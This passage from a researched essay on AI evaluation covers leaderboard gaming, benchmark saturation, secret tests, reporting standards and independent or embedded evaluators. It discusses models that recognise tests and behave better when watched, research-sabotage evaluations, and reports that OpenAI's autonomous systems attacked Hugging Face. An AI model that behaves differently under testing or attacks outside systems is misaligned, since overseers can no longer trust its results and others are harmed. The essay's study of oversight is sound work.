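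Choosing the best of many entries causes the winner's curse again. If 27 equally good variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. To see the effect on the real leaderboard, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. These scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though elsewhere the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants.

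In its reply, Arena pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, and that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter several variants.

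Arena is right about the identical copies, since a 17-point difference between them is well within chance. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. The simulated variants differ in true quality, so part of the 50 points comes from finding a better model, while Arena's 11 points come only from luck. Fresh votes remove the luck but not the advantage of having had 27 chances to discover what Arena's voters like. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena didn't address this issue in its first short replies, because companies that can hide their weaker results have a strong incentive to enter dozens of models.

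More entries also give a company more of the visitors' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to human votes. That seems a fair criticism of the number, but it would be surprising if training on real prompts didn't help at all.

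Llama 4 also caused a dispute that luck can't explain. Meta's launch announcement in April 2025, which Willison reproduces, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version came second on the leaderboard, but the standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena published over 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. The two versions' scores were closer than their ranks suggest, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score.

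Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems with running the models. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The published score was for a different version from the one that people could download.

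Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a provider that wants a score shortly before a public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If a model was tested anonymously, its score stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena still allows multiple variants and gives their results only to the provider, so readers can't tell how many variants the provider tested to get a score.

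### Saturation

Even if nobody games a test, it can stop separating the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. They examined 60 text benchmarks and compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, saturation index = exp(−R²)

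SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of them.

These counts depend heavily on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86% on such a test, the saturation index is 0.86. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low. When they tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% remained in the same band out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are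 saturated.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years), but the trend in the saturation index was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that years of optimising against a fixed target bring scores closer together, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the number of items. Private tests did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is very weak evidence against keeping tests private.

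Saturation may simply mean that the best models have mastered the task. A saturated test can still help a buyer reject a product that scores 60% when its rivals score above 90%, but it is little help in choosing among those rivals. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers refresh the items regularly and decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

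Tests of how a model chooses to behave have another weakness, because the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Let f be its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and r the share of test runs in which it suspects one and therefore behaves perfectly. The evaluator will observe a failure rate of f(1 − r).

Suppose two models never mistake real use for a test. The first fails 2% of the time and never recognises the test, so its observed failure rate is also 2%. The second fails 5% of the time but recognises 80% of test runs and doesn't fail in those, so its observed rate is 1%. The second model has half the observed failure rate of the first but is two and a half times as likely to fail in real use.

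*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes a way to investigate why models suspect they are being tested, using tests of whether they sabotage research. A model may become suspicious because of the task, for example if it involves high-stakes work that people don't yet give to AI systems, or because of the environment, such as the software around it. Suspicion caused by the task is less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. The researchers therefore collected records of deployed models at work, so that they could separate the two causes by comparing deployment with the test. Extra suspicion in the test that the tasks don't explain points to an artificial environment, which evaluators can try to make more realistic.

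A result can still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested. A model can say that it is probably being tested and then behave as it would have anyway, or it can change its behaviour without mentioning the test. So it's best to measure behaviour as well as suspicion, ideally by giving the model the same task with and without clues that it is a test.

### NIST's sequestered tests

The most direct defence against contamination is a sequestered test, whose items the evaluator withholds from developers. NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on this principle in July and hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests. Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and in return learn how leading models perform on the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics.

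AITE began with three tests of models that process images and text. The first results are for a single open-source model from fall 2025, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls "Example Model 1". Lower numbers are better on all three tests:

| Task | Trials | Metric | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell from an image whether it shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
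| Decide whether a set of genetic variants has been identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Decide from three video frames whether a public safety event is occurring | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The genome metric gives equal weight to false alarms and misses. If it is their simple average, the example model did worse than a program that always answers "yes", which would score 0.5. One model's results aren't enough for a comparison, but NIST reports the uncertainty in its results, which many leaderboards don't.

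NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme still has few of either. Some generalisation might become possible when it has many more. NIST also says that its reports don't endorse any product.

AITE addresses selective reporting as well as contamination. NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation that submitted it, so a company can't enter 27 variants and show only the best. But NIST must also publish the plan and metric for each test so that developers can submit suitable models, and this lets them practise the format on their own data. A data provider that also builds models would have a larger advantage, since it would know the items in its own test.

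### Rankings and equal preparation

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the study of test practice, thinks that benchmarks can be useful despite these problems. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". One reason they can be useful is that models may keep the same ranking even when their absolute scores change. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites earlier research on image recognition, where even minor changes in the test data often altered models' scores, but their ranking tended to carry over to other tests.

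If fitting to the test adds eight points to every system's score, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. A clinic that only wants the better of two agents can rely on the ranking, but a clinic that will buy an agent only if it handles 95% of letters correctly needs accurate scores.

With language models, the order also becomes unreliable, because developers prepare their models for different tasks and to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking with Kendall's τ:

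τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order)/all pairs

The average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs in the same order, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

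This is a large effect, and the wide range of model sizes can't explain it, since the same models took part both times. However, the method measures a model's potential after training for a task. That suits an IT supplier that plans to fine-tune a model for referral letters, but a clinic buying a finished agent needs to know how it performs as sold. The method removes some of the differences in preparation that the clinic would be paying for.

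Equal preparation is also difficult because it requires suitable training data and a developer that allows fine-tuning. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. This method brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, substantially closer together.

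Rankings can also change when the task stays the same. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered the wording, length or language of test items for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. The average τ between the rankings before and after was only 0.555 on English data and 0.761 on multilingual data. Repeating the same alteration changed the order less than the alteration itself did, so randomness wasn't the main cause. Hardt's argument is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check for each kind of system. A buyer can rely much more on a ranking if it stays much the same when the items are replaced and reworded.

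### Checking a test that nobody can see

Outsiders can't check a secret test for faults or judge whether its items measure the property it is named for. The physicists who traced apparent errors by leading models to faulty graders and benchmarks had to read the questions and answer keys. If the tests had been secret, the same faults would have kept lowering the models' scores.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses these risks for private evaluators, meaning organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. It counts both Arena and Scale AI, a company that runs leaderboards with its own unpublished questions, as private evaluators. People who rely on either organisation's rankings have to trust it to write sound items, keep them secret and treat every developer alike. The organisation's independence from developers therefore matters much more than it does for a public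 test.

Secret items may also leak during the test. If an evaluator sends them to a proprietary model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. Running the model on the evaluator's computers avoids this, but the developer must hand over a valuable model. AITE promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

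An evaluator that keeps its test items secret can still publish the protocol and some sample items, let outside experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release each batch after retiring it. Retired items let people check old results and find faults in the answer key, though only after buyers have acted on the scores. The evaluator also needs a steady supply of new items and must link each batch to the last with a bridge test.

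Keeping the test secret is easier and more valuable when the buyer is choosing a single agent. The clinic can keep its 200 letters to itself, read every one and correct any mistakes in the marking. Another clinic that wants to use the result would have to trust that the first had done all this, or ask to see the letters, which contain patients' records.

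## Reporting a result so that others can compare it

A second clinic may want to rerun the first clinic's test on its own letters, or compare the 62% score with another agent's. To do either, it needs to know what the first clinic did, and most published results include very little of that information.

### What a record should contain

Here is a fictional record for agent A:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
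| System | Agent A, release 3.2, with the maker's own scaffold and prompts |
| Access | The maker's hosted service, 5–6 October 2026 |
| Settings | Maker's defaults; temperature not disclosed; limit of 30 tool calls and ten minutes per letter |
| Instructions | The clinic's booking rules, attached in full |
| Test items | 200 letters drawn at random from those received in May; not published because they contain patients' records; two made-up examples attached |
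| Harness | The clinic's own script, version 1.1, with a frozen copy of the booking system |
| Attempts | One per letter; four crashes counted as failures |
| Scoring | Correct if the record, the appointment and the urgency flag are all right; two nurses marked each letter and a third settled disagreements |
| Result | 124 of 200 correct, or 62% (95% interval 55–68%); marks for each letter attached |
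| Who ran it | The clinic; the maker gave free access but did not see the letters |
| Not shown | Accuracy at other clinics or on handwritten letters; the rate of missed emergencies, because only 11 letters were urgent |

The dates matter because a company can change a hosted product without changing its name. Writing "not disclosed" for the temperature is better than leaving it out, because it shows that the maker didn't provide the value, not that the clinic failed to report it. The last row is there to keep people from using the score for claims it can't support. For example, even if the agent flagged all 11 urgent letters, the 95% upper bound on its rate of missed emergencies would be 24%.

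The marks for each letter are probably the most useful attachment, because using them cuts the margin of error on agent A's lead over B from 9.6 points to 5.5. The file needs to contain only letter numbers and marks, so the clinic can share it without revealing anything about its patients.

A report that compares several systems should also say which scores its authors measured and which they copied. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reran the competing models under one setup, while 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Authors sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run the other model, but readers still need to know.

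The report should also mention any departure from the usual version of a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick a single right answer. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, where a model must find all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability that the easier version had not shown.

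### A common format for results

Even complete records are hard to compare if every organisation arranges them differently. Batzner and colleagues designed the Every Eval Ever format to hold results from leaderboards, papers and test harnesses alike. It has five blocks:

1. The source: who ran the test, how they are related to the developer, and whether the result comes from a document or directly from a test run.
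2. The model, and the service or software that ran it.
3. The settings, such as temperature and stopping rules.
4. The scores, with their range, their uncertainty and whether higher or lower is better. A score of 0.31 could be good on a test of toxicity and poor on a test of coding.
5. Optionally, the prompt, output and score for each item.

The required fields identify the run, its source, the test software, the model and the results. The format also requires the date the record was created, but the settings and the date of the test are optional. A stricter format would have excluded most existing results. Unknown settings stay visibly missing, and contributors may not fill in a default. When two sources disagree, the collection keeps both results.

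The drawback is that a valid record can be almost useless for rerunning a test. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results in 31 reporting formats, and Batzner and colleagues calculated how often contributors had filled in some of the fields:

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Location of the benchmark | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
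| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the output | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, so they describe a typical format. A reader who looks up a result at random will find the service that ran the model missing or listed as "unknown" 98% of the time. This figure differs so much from the equal-weight average because a few sources dominate the collection. One of them, alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, supplied 71% of the runs.

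### The Evaluation Cards audit

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that combines results in this format with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. They reviewed 52 papers to decide what a report should contain, then used software to check the combined records. In June 2026 the records covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

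The software makes four checks. For reproducibility, it looks for the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the harness, the plan of the evaluation and its limits. If any of these is missing, it flags the result. For completeness, it calculates the share of 28 fields that are filled in for each benchmark, with part marks for some. For provenance, it records whether the score came from the developer (a first-party result) or an independent body (a third-party result). For comparability, it flags a score as divergent when

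(highest score − lowest score)/(range of the metric) > 0.05

so on a scale from 0 to 100, the scores must differ by more than five points.

The main findings have several different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic field for rerunning is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Basic fields filled in developers' reports | 0.0% | 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both sides had reported |
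| Basic fields filled in third-party reports | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Parties' scores diverged | 7.2% | The roughly 900 pairs with more than one party |
| Organisations' scores diverged | 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

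The 98.2% of results reported by a single party usually came from someone other than the developer. For example, OpenAI reported only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. The 181 groups can come from at most 181 pairs, so more than 700 of the roughly 900 pairs apparently had no metric on which two organisations' scores could be compared. The 7.2% figure counts these pairs as not diverging, although nobody could have found a divergence in them. The 51.9% figure better measures how often organisations disagree when they report the same thing, but it is based on only 94 divergent groups.

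### How far to trust the audit

The software can only check what is in its database. If someone copies a score from a table in a developer's report, they may leave out the temperature, even if the report gives it in an appendix. This could also explain part of the gap between 0.0% and 16.6%. Test harnesses can record settings automatically, so a third party that contributes its harness logs will fill in more fields than a developer whose scores come from a published table, even if both documented their tests equally well.

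The figure for benchmark documentation has a more serious problem. Most of the 28 fields come from descriptions that a language model writes from a benchmark's papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had been matched with one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the rest. The median of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, therefore seems to reflect mainly the missing descriptions, and is weak evidence that the benchmarks' makers documented them badly.

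The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Suppose two organisations test a model that would get 60% of all questions right, each on its own sample of 200 questions. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 30% of the time by chance alone. If both use the same questions, chance plays a smaller part. With two separate samples of 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would be almost six standard errors, but the software wouldn't flag it. The threshold is also the same near the top of the scale as in the middle.

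The 96.5% isn't an estimate for all AI evaluations either, because the corpus isn't a random sample. Reuel and colleagues say it contains too many English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models. The software also has to recognise that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model. In samples of 200 names of each type, it identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it splits one benchmark into two, results from two organisations will look like single reports, and if it merges two benchmarks, it may report a false divergence.

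The reproducibility check passes any result reported with a temperature and a maximum output length, but rerunning a test also requires the prompts and the exact model version. So some of the 3.5% of results that pass would fail a stricter check, even if the database misses many published settings.

Two studies based directly on developers' reports avoid the database problem and still find large gaps. Besides counting copied scores, *The novelty exposed* found third-party evaluations in only eight of its 40 reports. Reed and two colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks that all three researchers had helped to write. None fully described how the developer had elicited the model's best performance. These reports were among the most detailed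 of the time, so it's reasonable to believe the audit's general conclusion that basic details are often missing, but not its exact percentages.

### NIST's draft on documentation

A standard could make reports more uniform. NIST published a draft of one in July 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST accepted comments until 16 September and plans to submit a revised version to a standards body, which may change it further. The standard would be voluntary.

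The draft has a template for documenting models and another for datasets. The model template requires only information that identifies the model. Evaluation is optional, so a document can conform without reporting any tests. A more detailed "default profile" recommends describing evaluation methods and results, but leaves uncertainty and third-party evaluation optional. It has no separate fields for prompts, sampling settings or the number of attempts, though a developer could describe them under methodology.

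This is much less than the record for agent A. The argument for it is that a template for every kind of model and organisation has to be flexible, and anyone may write a stricter profile for a particular field. A group of hospitals, for example, could require confidence intervals and the number of attempts from every vendor. Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend publishing one version for people and another that software can read, which would make it easier to collect results together with their settings.

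The draft covers datasets and models but not whole systems, which is a bigger limitation for the clinic. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes agent A's scaffold and tools, and even the filters that many companies put around a language model. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a US advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems in response to an earlier outline. The July draft leaves systems to future work because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature.

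### Why developers leave details out

Documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, but that doesn't explain every omission. Once a test has run, adding the sampling temperature to the report takes seconds, and developers may leave it out because nobody asks for it.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' own (first-party) reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. The comparison is rather unfair to developers, because the researchers found many of the third-party reports by searching for evaluations of these topics, but counted developers' release reports even if they didn't mention the topics.

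Their ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models reveal more about motives. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of good methods. Good methods may be lacking for bias and privacy, but developers evidently know how to report environmental impact, since they did so much more often before late 2023. Ten interviews, mostly from Europe and North America, can't show how common each motive is.

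Withholding some details is easier to justify than withholding others. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation methods because the methods could help attackers or are commercially valuable. Developers also have a reason to be vague because full details would help a competitor show that a comparison was unfair.

For 16 of the 23 comparable items on the STREAM checklist, at least one of the three reports provided at least part of the information. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no labelled intervals. Google DeepMind would find it hard to argue that the human scores were too sensitive to publish, since two competitors had published them.

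### What developers can disclose safely

Most of the entries in agent A's record would be safe to publish for almost any system. The version, temperature, limits, number of items and attempts, scoring rule and confidence interval don't help anyone build a weapon, and a competitor would learn little from them. For the rest, a developer has several options short of silence:

- It can publish one example question with the dangerous part removed, such as the name of a pathogen. This shows readers what kind of task the test contains, and one question contaminates future models far less than the whole test would.
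- It can give the full prompts and elicitation methods to an independent body, which then states publicly whether they followed good practice. Readers have to trust that body.
- It can publish a cryptographic hash of a secret test plan before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. If the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed the plan after seeing the results. This doesn't show that the plan was any good.

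Amironesei and Dunietz suggest writing different versions of the documents for different audiences, since customers and regulators may need details that a company would not publish. Multiple versions are harder to keep up to date, and outside researchers, who are often the ones who find errors in tests, may see less than regulators do.

### The same evidence for specialists and policy readers

The Evaluation Cards tool presents the same records in two ways, because a specialist wants every setting while an official may have ten minutes. The research mode lists each missing field. When scores diverge, it gives the size of the gap and the differences in testing behind it, for example a gap of 0.07 between tests that used different temperatures and numbers of worked examples. It also shows the metric's range and how any language model used as a grader was set up.

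The summary mode, which is the default, uses sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented". It shows who reported a score and describes each benchmark in three notes, which cover what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. It reduces the metric to a statement such as "Higher scores rank higher". Neither mode gives grades or pass marks, because Reuel and colleagues worry that developers would present complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation.

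The summary is easier to read, but its warnings don't help much with choosing a model. If 96.5% of results have the same kind of gap, an official who compares two models will nearly always see a similar warning on both. The official needs to know whether the missing setting could plausibly change which model ranks higher, and the tool can't show that unless someone has tested both models under several settings.

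The researchers interviewed only 12 people (ten elsewhere in the paper), whom they recruited through their own networks. The interviewees were mostly positive, and one called the time saved "huge". The researchers plan further usability studies, but they haven't yet tested whether either mode leads readers to better decisions.

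## Who does the testing and what a certificate attests

In the fictional record for agent A, the clinic ran the test itself. Many buyers can't do that, so they rely on a test by the agent's maker, an outside evaluator, a government institute or a company that sells certificates. How much confidence a score deserves depends partly on who ran the test.

### Four sources of assurance

| Source | What it can see | Who pays | Who may publish | What could bias it |
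|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test | Everything, including unreleased models and training data | The developer | The developer, which can leave out bad results | It sells the system |
| Outside evaluator given access | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer, donors or both | Usually the evaluator, after the developer has asked for redactions | It wants the developer to invite it back |
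| Government institute | Public models, and whatever developers choose to share | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements with developers | It needs developers' goodwill, and its government may want to promote the industry |
| Accredited certifier | Documents, procedures and test results within the scope of the scheme | The applicant | The certifier confirms the certificate, but the applicant usually keeps the detailed report | The applicant can take its business to another certifier |

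The developer has the most access to the system and the strongest motive to find a good result. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, warned at a workshop that evaluations can be biased when companies write and grade their own tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write that these evaluations also serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A figure the developer publishes may be accurate, but readers usually can't tell which other figures the developer left out.

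Outside evaluators can check such figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they can confirm a developer's safety claims, use independent methods and contribute expertise. But they usually need the developer's permission. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer fully protected people who tested its models in good faith, and that company policies often discouraged them.

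Government institutes depend on developers for access, though not for money. A guest on a Lawfare podcast described an AI safety institute as a government-backed scientific office that isn't necessarily a regulator. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that safety testing relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay against relying on evaluators, quotes the UK's institute as saying that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. A buyer who takes "tested by the government" to mean "found safe" would therefore be assuming more than the institute claims.

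An evaluator's beliefs can be a source of bias, as can money and access. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. An evaluator who expects danger might look harder for it or interpret ambiguous behaviour as sinister. The best remedy is probably to publish the methods and records so that sceptics can check them, as it is for an evaluator who is too friendly to the developer.

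### The access that companies promised in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

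Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company developing it before it is released. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it uses it. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still a good one, because no test of a released model can show how a company supervises its unreleased ones.

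In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out five conditions for making such arrangements credible. In November the non-profit research lab Transluce published the terms of its six-week pilot at OpenAI in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so the two can be compared:

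| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The evaluator has editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on its findings | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace, and must approve the staff |
| The company embeds several organisations and lets them report disagreements | Transluce is one of four assessors |
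| The evaluator may publish findings after a time-limited redaction process that protects only a few listed interests | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information"; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| The company can't retaliate, and funding continues after unflattering findings | Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
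| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments | Transluce gets a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most because, if the worst risks arise before release, Transluce may see evidence of them that it can't share with the public. The board's committee will receive the full report, which provides some oversight but doesn't help a buyer. In the agreement's favour, Transluce can announce which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-like".

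The other assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily, but an employee who needed approval for most conversations could not do much of a normal job.

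A month earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Early evidence suggests that similar access can produce uncomfortable findings. In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development, and according to NPR, the report caused concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors.

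However, the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is right. An evaluator with access to a developer's offices and systems still needs a question, a method and a result that could have come out differently. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's stated safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This makes the question clear, but it is a form of claim validation, so a developer can pass by claiming very little.

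Deep access also doesn't make results comparable. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. If another evaluator studies how a second company monitors its agents, nobody could tell from the two reports which company's model is safer, even if both evaluators do excellent work. A buyer would need the evaluators to ask at least some of the same questions at every company. Transluce will at least document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to see how much access differed between evaluations.

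### Whether to license evaluators

California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes the basic conflict of interest in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, and some have told her that they need to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Without lying, an evaluator can respond to this pressure by choosing a less awkward question or describing a serious failure in milder words.

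One response is to change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients, and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. This would help most if the fund also chose the evaluators, because an evaluator picked by the company it assesses would still have almost as much reason to please that company.

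Another response is for the government to license evaluators. In September, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. The first, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework with requirements for the verifiers' expertise and methods, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill.

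A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises it, an Under Secretary would license and oversee verifiers. They would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. A third-party auditor would also certify that each large developer follows its own framework. These are separate questions, because a developer can faithfully follow an inadequate framework.

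The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill for using specialists' expertise without writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, adds that competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. A careless evaluator without a licence risks only its reputation, and that damage may take years to appear.

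Objections come from industry and from critics of evaluation who want stricter rules. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, which Cybersecurity Dive says caused immediate controversy. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

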